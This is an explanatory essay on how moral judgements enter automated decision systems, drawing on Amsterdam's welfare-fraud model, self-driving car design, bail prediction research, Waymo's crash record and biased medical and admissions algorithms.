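# Should Human Moral Judgements Be Built into Automated Decision Systems?

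## What an automated decision system is and how a moral judgement gets into one

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles a decision about people by applying a rule or a learned model to data. A learned model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past examples. Public agencies use these systems to select benefit claims for investigation, courts use them to score defendants, and hospitals use them to score patients. Self-driving cars also contain them. A moral judgement is a judgement about what someone ought to do, or about whose interests count and how much. People disagree about how much human moral judgement these systems should contain. Some think automation exists largely to reduce human error, so designers should include as little moral judgement as they can. Others think value judgements enter anyway through the goals, the data and the rules, and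 that people should choose them openly.

There is no consensus definition of an automated decision system, as the privacy organisation EPIC notes in *What's in a name?*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that a business falls outside the Californian rule if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

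### One benefit-fraud flag, part by part

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, is a good system to examine because the city shared its code and documents. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed it over eight months for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law barred the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and gave them totals. The city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier figures.

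Before Smart Check, a member of staff read each application and passed doubtful ones to an investigator. The model replaced that first reading. Applications it flagged went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, call meetings and visit the applicant's home, but a flag did not mean refusal.

Before the model can score an application, the designers have to choose the target, which is the quantity they train the model to predict. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection. No record exists of which applicants truly deserve investigation, so the city used a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Its proxy was the label "investigation worthy" from past cases. The city admitted that this labelling left room for subjective interpretation.

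The training data came from past investigations. If caseworkers had been quicker to label a foreigner's application than a Dutch person's, a model fitted to their labels would tend to repeat that pattern. Lighthouse Reports raises this possibility, but the evidence is mixed. The old manual process seems to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones, and women more often than men. More than half of the training examples also carried the label, although staff had flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population.

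The model took 15 pieces of information from each application. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the kinds as address and housing, earlier benefits, assets, and income. None stated gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some could correlate with those characteristics. The model turned this information into a prediction, in the form of a risk score, and the city set 0.56 as the threshold above which an application was investigated. A lower threshold misses fewer faulty applications (false negatives), but it also sends investigators after more people who have done nothing wrong (false positives). The data alone can't determine the right threshold, so somebody has to decide how many needless investigations to accept for each error caught.

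The city then set a constraint, a limit on how the errors may be distributed. It wanted the share of people wrongly flagged to be about equal across groups. In the first model this share was 17.68 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 percent for Dutch ones, and the gap between non-Western and Western nationals was wider still. The developers therefore reweighted the training examples, giving Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among cases with the label, and doing the reverse among cases without it. Most of the gap disappeared in testing. The city chose this measure on the moral grounds that an investigation without cause harms the person investigated and that this burden ought to fall evenly. The first model did worse for Dutch applicants on a different measure, the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.60 percent for them and 33.33 percent for non-Dutch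 applicants.

Flagged applications went to human review, in which a person checks the system's output and may overrule it. One enforcement employee checked whether the application really merited investigation, another investigated, and an official from a different department made the decision. The city therefore wrote in the Algorithm Register that "there is no automated decision-making". This is a fair description of the final grant or refusal, but the flag largely determined which applicants the enforcement staff examined, and that is the decision that hurts an honest applicant. Smart Check clearly counts as an automated decision system under the Canadian definition, which includes systems that only assist human judgement.

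The reweighted model did badly in a live pilot in 2023. Investigations increased, but the share that found anything hardly changed. The bias also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold too low for a population with so few problem cases, but finds the reversal harder to explain. The city had chosen its fairness rule with some care, but the rule did not hold on live applications. The city shelved the project that November.

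### The same parts in a car

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), a legal and engineering study of self-driving cars, describes how software first combines the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (range-finding by laser), and neural networks pick out obstacles, vehicles and pedestrians. A second component predicts where each of these will move next. The trajectory planner then scores possible paths and speeds with a cost function, a formula that adds up whatever the designers want the car to avoid, and selects the option with the lowest score.

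Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expected developers of self-driving cars to rely on a partially observable Markov decision process, a model that closely fits the repeated decisions involved in driving. At each step, the software assigns probabilities to the possible states of the road and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the coming steps, using a reward that engineers define. It then observes the result and picks again.

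Suppose a self-driving car's cost function penalizes delay and the chance of hitting someone. When the car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, the relative size of the two penalties determines how long it waits and how closely it passes. The engineer who set the penalties may never have thought of this as a moral matter, but they determine how much of the passengers' time the car will give up for the cyclist's safety. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) considers animals on the road. Hitting a squirrel may be safer than swerving violently, a deer can injure the people in the car, and many drivers would want to spare a dog if possible. The programmer has to give each of these considerations some weight.

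### Explicit and implicit encoding

Amsterdam knowingly reweighted its data on moral grounds. This is explicit encoding, which means deliberately writing a moral judgement into a system as a rule, weight or limit. Implicit encoding means letting one in through a technical choice, such as which data to use or what quantity to predict. Smart Check's designers did this too when they trained it on old labels, because they took over the caseworkers' notions of who deserved suspicion without anyone having to state them.

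The distinction concerns how a judgement got into the system, and has little to do with whether the judgement is good. One engineer might leave a threshold wherever accuracy on the test data is highest, while a city council might argue about wrongful investigations for a month and vote for the same number. Both systems would flag the same people, but an applicant could ask the council for its reasons.

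### Three questions and three answers

People arguing about these systems often shift between three questions. The first is whether to automate a decision at all. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, called this "a difficult question" for fraud detection in an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, and suggested that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. The second is whether designers who do automate a decision should write moral judgements into the system, and the third is whose judgements to use.

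*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes a dispute over the Moral Machine, an online survey about unavoidable crashes. The researchers behind the survey argue that the rules for self-driving cars must take account of public morality, or people will refuse to use the cars. The philosopher John Harris replies that decisions about life and death should come from slow legal and moral deliberation, not from gut reactions to cartoon-like vignettes.

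A person can answer each question without committing to an answer on the others. Someone may oppose fraud algorithms altogether and still think that a city that uses one should publish its fairness rule. Someone else may welcome driverless cars and want explicit rules for them, but distrust surveys as a source of those rules. Sometimes people who object to "putting ethics into machines" are objecting to the people who would choose the ethics.

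People give three main answers to the question of what to do with these moral judgements. The first is to encode them openly. Lin argues that since the design process already implies ethics, designers do better to recognise this and involve the wider community. The second is to keep moral judgements out as far as possible. *According to Whose Morals?* describes a "minimalism" that seeks to avoid dilemmas rather than program ethical answers to them, which in practice means concentrating on preventing collisions. The third is to leave the judgement to a person. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's rules, as they stood in 2024, let software decide alone where the likely impact was small and reversible, but required a human to make the final decision where the effects could be hard or impossible to undo. In a car, leaving the judgement to a person means handing control back to the driver.

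### The trolley problem and why cars revived it

Much of the argument about self-driving cars has drawn on a puzzle from moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, onto another, where there is one. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each case exchanges one life for five, yet people readily say that the driver should steer towards the one, and most are appalled at the judge. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to give aid. The driver will injure someone whichever way the tram goes, and so should injure as few as possible, while the judge would be injuring one person in order to aid others. Thomson (1985),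 in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing injures nobody, so on Foot's account throwing the switch should be wrong, but to Thomson it seemed permissible. Yet a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. Lillehammer points out in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection that shares Thomson's title, that the trolley problem is to explain the difference between two such cases, rather than to decide what to do in one of them. Thomson later decided that the bystander may not throw the switch.

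Driverless cars revived the puzzle because a programmer, not a driver, makes the choice, and makes it long before any crash. When a driver reacts within a second or two and swerves into someone, most people call it an accident. A programmer has time to think, and in Lin's view therefore takes on a responsibility to do better than a driver's reflexes. In a 2015 interview on the Stanford CIS website, Lin called writing the response in advance "pre-scripting the accident". According to Nyholm, the press took up the comparison at about the same time.

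Roff thinks the trolley comparison is misleading. Driving software has to choose continually under uncertainty, whereas Thomson's bystander chooses once and knows what will happen on each track. To handle a trolley case, a learning system would also need to train on many versions of it, and someone would first have to specify the right answer, which philosophers cannot agree on. Nyholm defends the comparison only modestly, arguing that even listing the differences helps to clarify what matters in real crashes. The two therefore disagree less than Roff's title suggests. Roff accepts that driving software involves value judgements, and locates them in the objectives that engineers set for every journey.

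### What "value-free" could mean

Someone who calls the choice of those objectives value-free may mean only that nobody wrote a moral rule into the system. Smart Check came close to this before the reweighting, since it had no feature for gender or ethnicity and no adjustment between groups. A stronger claim is that nothing in the system's behaviour depends on anyone's view of what matters, which would also exclude implicit encoding. Smart Check does not meet this standard, because its labels and threshold both depend on such views.

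Some parts of a system come closer to the stronger standard than others. Whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian does not depend on anyone's values. But how sure the car must be before it brakes hard, with a lorry close behind, depends on how much risk to the occupants is acceptable for the pedestrian's sake. Lin argues that weights of this kind are "not intrinsic to or discoverable by science or engineering", so people have to set them.

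Even an instruction to do the least harm involves a moral judgement. Lin imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. That rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises expected harm would hit them, penalising the person who took precautions. Whether an engineer accepts this or finds it unjust and adds a correction, they have taken a position on fairness. A designer who wants to keep moral judgement out can accept Lin's argument and still claim that a system with few such positions is better than one with many.

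## The argument from human error

People who want as little moral judgement as possible in automated systems usually argue from human error. They argue that people judge inconsistently and often with bias, and that a fixed rule is less prone to both because it treats the same facts the same way every time. They conclude that we should use rules for these decisions where we can and, since the purpose is to get rid of human error, that designers should put as little moral judgement into the rules as they can.

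Much evidence bears on whether people judge inconsistently and whether rules do better. But even if rules always did better, it would not follow that moral judgements should be kept out of automated systems. That conclusion also requires showing that moral judgement is one of the errors automation should remove, or at least tends to bring those errors with it. Suppose one judge jails a defendant whom the judge in the next courtroom would have released. Any fixed rule would end this inconsistency, including one that explicitly treats a needless jailing as twice as bad as a missed court date, because the software would apply that value to every defendant alike.

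The missing premise could be that each moral judgement a designer adds may do a lot of harm before anyone notices. A judge's moral mistakes affect only the defendants who come before that judge, and other judges may err in the opposite direction. But a mistaken moral weight in software that a whole state uses affects every defendant in the same direction. People also can't check a moral weight against what later happens, as they can with a prediction. This is a serious worry, but it applies just as much to the moral judgements that enter through training data or a threshold, which affect just as many people and are harder to find. It is therefore a reason to leave out explicit moral judgements only if doing so reduces the total number.

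### Clinicians, judges and formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for rules in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked how best to combine the information one already has about a person. In the clinical method, somebody thinks the information over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a view. In the mechanical method, a formula or other fixed procedure produces the answer. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl later surveyed 136 studies comparing the two methods and concluded that the mechanical method almost always did at least as well.

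In many studies where formulas predict "at least as well" as clinicians, the two are nearly tied. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half of them the formula had no large advantage. Even when the two are nearly tied, the formula has the advantage of being cheap to run and easy to inspect. But these studies compared only predictions, and didn't test whether a formula is any better than a clinician at deciding how much a missed diagnosis matters compared with an unnecessary treatment.

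In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. Bias is error in a consistent direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes two kinds of noise in criminal courts: different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

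Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on judges and find plenty of noise and bias. Asylum judges' decisions differ enormously even when courts assign cases at random. Some sequences of decisions suggest the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Judges also seem to use much less information than they claim to. In one bail experiment, a simple rule with only two factors best described how 75.5 percent of the participants decided.

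A fixed rule removes noise because the same inputs always give the same output, but it does not remove bias. Amsterdam's Smart Check ran the same formula on every welfare application and still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

Some of the variation between judges comes from their values rather than from mistakes about the facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that strict judges accept more needless jailing to prevent crime, while lenient judges accept more crime to avoid needless jailing. Two judges could therefore agree exactly on how risky a defendant is and still disagree about what to do. Ideology can also distort how judges read the evidence, which is a less defensible source of disagreement. It's unfair that a defendant's liberty should depend on which judge is sitting that day. But whoever replaces the two judges with one rule to remove this variation has to adopt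 the strict judge's position, the lenient judge's, or some other, and so makes a moral judgement for every courtroom.

### The bail simulation

The best-known evidence that software could beat judges comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Soon after each arrest, a judge had to decide whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. The researchers trained a model on recorded facts, such as the current charge and any past offences, to predict what defendants would do if released. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. In the study's headline results, "crime" mainly meant failure to appear in court, and that choice of target is open to question.

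Such a model is hard to compare with judges because the records show how released defendants behaved, but nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done. They might not have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something the record doesn't contain, such as a gang tattoo. The researchers got around much of this problem because cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Lenient judges released many of the sort of people whom strict judges jailed, so the lenient judges' cases showed how those people tended to behave. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done.

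They then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk first. If the policy jailed as many people as the judges had, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent. It could instead jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

These gains were possible because of errors in the judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also put too much weight on the current charge, so they often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treated low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious.

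Following a second model, trained to predict the judges' own decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, reduced crime more than the judges themselves did. This model reproduced the judges' general priorities, including their moral views and habitual biases, but removed the variation from case to case. So automation can provide at least some of its benefit by applying people's values consistently, without removing them.

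The two headline figures are also alternatives. A city could use the better predictions to reduce crime, jail fewer people, or do some of each. The simulation shows how much crime and jailing would result from each choice, but it doesn't determine which one the city should make.

### Later findings on bail

This was a simulation on records more than a decade old, and later work is less favorable to software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about the judges' aims. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Results improved when a model took over the decisions in which judges made such mistakes. When the model took over every decision, whether results improved depended on the policy preferences assumed.

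A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the software. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known score that uses age and eight or so facts about a person's criminal history but does not use race or gender. Another formula turns the score into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return. The judge saw the recommendation only in a randomly selected set of hearings.

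The interim data covered 1,891 first arrests. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in about 30 percent of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher. Seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. No court let the score decide alone, so the researchers calculated upper and lower bounds on how it would have performed. The score alone would have produced substantially more false positives (cash bail for people who would have behaved if released), especially for non-white arrestees. There was generally no significant difference in false negatives.

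To compare the score with the judge overall, the researchers added the share of false negatives to ℓ times the share of false positives, where ℓ is how many times as bad a false positive is as a false negative. When the outcome was failure to appear, the evidence favoured the judge if ℓ was at least 1.63, meaning that needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. When the outcome was new violent crime, the evidence favoured the judge if ℓ was at least 0.35. Below these values the evidence was ambiguous, and it did not favour the score at any value between 0.01 and 100.

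The trial does not refute the New York simulation. It took place in one county, the interim data covered only about 40 percent of the enrolled cases, and the score is a simple points system, whereas the New York model used far more flexible machine learning. The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide the same cases, and it too recommended cash bail needlessly often. Llama 3 is well behind current models, so this result provides little evidence about what software could do now. The trial does show that a perfectly consistent rule can still do worse than the person it would replace.

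Formulas do better in other comparisons. Dressel and Farid found that laypeople predicted reoffending about as well as statistical tools did. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) later got nearly the same result under the same conditions, but algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they tried. The gap was particularly wide when participants did not learn immediately whether each answer was right. Judges don't get immediate feedback either, so this condition is more realistic.

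The tools in use, however, are only modest predictors. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools ranked roughly three in ten pairs the wrong way round. The case for automating bail decisions is therefore reasonable but far from overwhelming, and it depends heavily on which tool is used.

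### The claim that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes

The argument from human error is most persuasive when applied to driving. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers. Slotkin thinks that we hold driverless cars to the standard of an idealised driver, and that people die because this slows the adoption of safer technology.

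Advocates often add that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. For instance, the trade magazine FenderBender, in *IIHS* (2020), cites safety experts as saying that humans cause nearly 94 percent. The number comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated several thousand crashes in the 2000s. For each crash, investigators recorded a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events before the collision. In a 2015 summary, the agency assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, but warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash.

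The last failure before a crash is often only one of several causes. Suppose a driver comes round an unlit bend at the speed limit and brakes too late for a broken-down lorry. The crash counts as driver error because the late braking is the last failure, although street lighting or a lower limit might also have prevented it. The 94 percent also includes both errors that software doesn't make, such as driving drunk, and errors that it can make, such as misjudging a gap in traffic. So the figure is not an estimate of how many crashes automation would prevent.

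The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, tried to produce such an estimate. Its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how researchers examined more than 5,000 crashes from the same federal survey and sorted the drivers' errors into five categories: failures to see a hazard, wrong predictions about other road users, bad decisions such as driving too fast, badly executed manoeuvres, and incapacity through drink, illness or sleep. The researchers then assumed that every vehicle was self-driving, and that these vehicles would see better than people and never be incapacitated, but would otherwise take the same risks.

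Crashes caused only by perception errors made up 23 percent of the total, and driver incapacity accounted for another 10 percent. If automation prevented only these crashes, it would eliminate about a third of the total, and even that would require sensors that worked perfectly. The remaining two thirds might still happen unless designers specifically programmed the cars to avoid the other kinds of error. IIHS cites the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software at first had trouble identifying Herzberg at the side of the road, then did not predict that she would cross, and then failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre.

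According to Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020), a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers objected to the study's assumption that automated cars could prevent only crashes due to poor perception or incapacity. The consortium put the avoidable share at about 72 percent. The objection is fair if the one-third figure is read as a forecast, but the study was about what would happen if cars drove too much like people. Its lead author, Alexandra Mueller, concluded that designers would have to put safety ahead of what riders prefer.

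Bad decisions, including speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40 percent of the crashes in the sample. Many of these decisions were deliberate. A driver who speeds to get to work on time may see the road well but accept some extra danger, part of it to other people. A car built to satisfy the same preference would consistently create the same danger. To remove this kind of human error, designers have to decide that other people's safety matters more than the rider's hurry. That is a moral judgement, and on the IIHS estimate most of the possible safety benefit depends on this and other deliberate choices about how the car drives. Anyone who wants to reduce human error in driving therefore has a strong reason to build in at least one moral judgement.

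### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 180 crashes involving any injury, 82 percent fewer than the little over 1,000 expected of human drivers. By the same comparison, crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent rarer, and those that injured cyclists 86 percent rarer.

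Waymo's researchers estimate the human benchmark for this comparison from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles and the kinds of road that Waymo's comparison covers. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, since one crash usually involves more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a company that knows only its own fleet's mileage.

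Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers adjust the human benchmark for injury crashes to include the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. They don't make this correction for serious-injury crashes, which if anything makes the human drivers look safer. They also weight the human figures towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates differ between cities and neighbourhoods. Human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one.

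The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a useful result, and none of the cities gets much snow. The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites research with the reinsurer Swiss Re that takes the age of the cars into account. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 percent fewer than recent models, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the gap. Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers as a separate group, so Waymo's cars haven't yet been compared with them.

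Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet of average safety would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. By chance, it could easily have one or six, and about one time in twenty it would have none. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and for now counts deaths within the serious-injury category. It also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, though Waymo was testing its own product.

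Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its research partners. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. IIHS, whose 2020 estimate was cautious, has since published its own analysis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. This figure covers crashes that a person would typically report to the police, a different category from Waymo's injury crashes, so the percentages need not match.

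Even IIHS could do this only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that US companies must report crashes to the federal government but not miles driven, and that other companies do not volunteer their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on the city streets where they operate, but this evidence does not extend to driverless cars in general.

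Waymo's reductions are much larger than the one third that IIHS expected from better perception and sobriety. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because IIHS imagined roads with no human drivers and Waymo's cars share the road with them. Some of Waymo's benefit presumably comes from design choices such as keeping to the speed limit, which many human drivers don't do, but nobody has yet worked out how much. Waymo's record is therefore evidence for a particular design that already puts safety ahead of speed in at least one respect, not for leaving moral judgement out of the software.

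### What counts as an error

The argument works so well for driving partly because people largely agree on what a mistake is. Hardly anyone, whatever their politics, thinks a crash that injures a pedestrian is a good outcome, so researchers can count such crashes and compare the totals. People do disagree about some less clear cases. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the road and waited for confirmation from remote staff, while human drivers honked and cut around them. Slotkin sees this as a failsafe that worked, since no cars crashed and nobody was hurt, but a city supervisor called for a hearing. Still, a dispute about blocked junctions casts little doubt on a count of serious injuries.

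Errors are harder to identify in bail decisions. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the error is plain to see, but jailing someone who would have come back to court and committed no crime leaves no record of a mistake. People also disagree about what bail decisions are for. Most of the "crime" in the New York simulation was failure to appear, and it is far from obvious that a person who would miss a hearing belongs in jail. The problem is worse in sentencing, where judges legitimately consider retribution and deterrence as well as risk. A long sentence for a low-risk offender looks like a mistake to someone who cares only about prediction, but others may consider it just.

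Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of Virginia, which introduced a risk tool to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. A tentative simulation suggests that if judges had always followed its recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. This is roughly what the legislature had wanted, but a voter who cares above all about preventing crime could conclude from the same results that the judges who ignored the tool were right.

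In welfare screening, there is even less to check decisions against. Amsterdam had only its caseworkers' past labels, so when Smart Check's result for an application differed from a caseworker's, the system might have been correcting a prejudice or missing a good reason for suspicion. To find out which, the city would have had to decide what justifies an investigation.

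## Value judgements in goals and training data

Designers who write no moral rule into a system still choose what it should predict and which records it should learn from. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum describe how such choices can lead to unfair treatment. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a credit program that marks people down for an ethnic surname is biased, but one that turns down people who repeatedly fail to pay their bills is not, because a lender has good reason to avoid them. Statistics alone can't establish that a system is biased, because someone also has to judge which grounds for refusal are reasonable.

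Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish three kinds of bias by source. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, customs or the designers' own attitudes, and would exist without the software. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. For example, when airline booking systems could fit only a few flights on a screen, an airline was at a disadvantage if the ranking regularly put its flights on later screens. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, because the users or their circumstances change. A program from the 1950s that matched American medical graduates with hospitals worked badly for couples who wanted posts near each other. This mattered little until more women entered medicine and such couples became common.

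A system can have more than one kind of bias. In Amsterdam's Smart Check, any prejudice in the caseworkers' labels would be pre-existing bias, while the threshold that proved too low in the live pilot is closer to emergent bias.

### Copying the selectors at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first round of admissions screening. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Franglen studied the way he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote the program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 both the program and the human assessors graded the applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

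The program inferred each applicant's race from their surname and place of birth, because the application form did not ask about it. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A Blot on the Profession* that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. (IEEE Spectrum puts the number of applicants at 2,500.) The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 equals roughly a tenth of the interviews it gave. About 70 percent of the people it interviewed received an offer.

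The high agreement rate showed only that the program closely followed the panel, not that the panel chose well, but the school's administrators took it as proof that the program could replace human selectors. If a panel marks women down, a program that treats women equally will agree with the panel less often, so a designer who keeps adjusting the program to increase agreement will tend to add the same penalty. As Lowry and Macpherson point out, the program introduced no new bias. Franglen could have built the panel's bias into the program without holding any view about women or immigrants, just by accepting the panel's past choices as the standard of a good decision.

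Making such a panel more consistent can even remove evidence of its bias. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) formally models how algorithms learn from human decisions and applies the model to résumé screening. Biased screeners who are inconsistent sometimes let through people they would usually reject. If those people do well, an algorithm trained on their results can learn that the screeners underrated them. If the screeners are consistent, the data contain too few such people, and the algorithm will codify the bias or make it worse. The St George's program could not have detected such underrating, however inconsistent the panel was, because Franglen fitted it to the panel's gradings and not to how students later performed.

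### Predicting spending in place of illness

One way to avoid copying people's judgements is to train a model on something that happened, such as how much a patient's care cost. American health systems do this to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

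The tool took in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

A given score predicted about the same spending for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were more ill than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. The Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

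This happened because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference averages $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and the study also cites evidence of mistrust among patients and bias among doctors. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if race is not one of its inputs.

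To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so a better target would not by itself produce such a large change.

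The researchers therefore also trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
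| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected a group with nearly twice the share of Black patients as the model trained on spending, and that group accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. There is a case for each target. The programme was partly meant to save money, and future spending is reasonable to predict for that purpose, although the evidence suggests that such programmes mostly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall.

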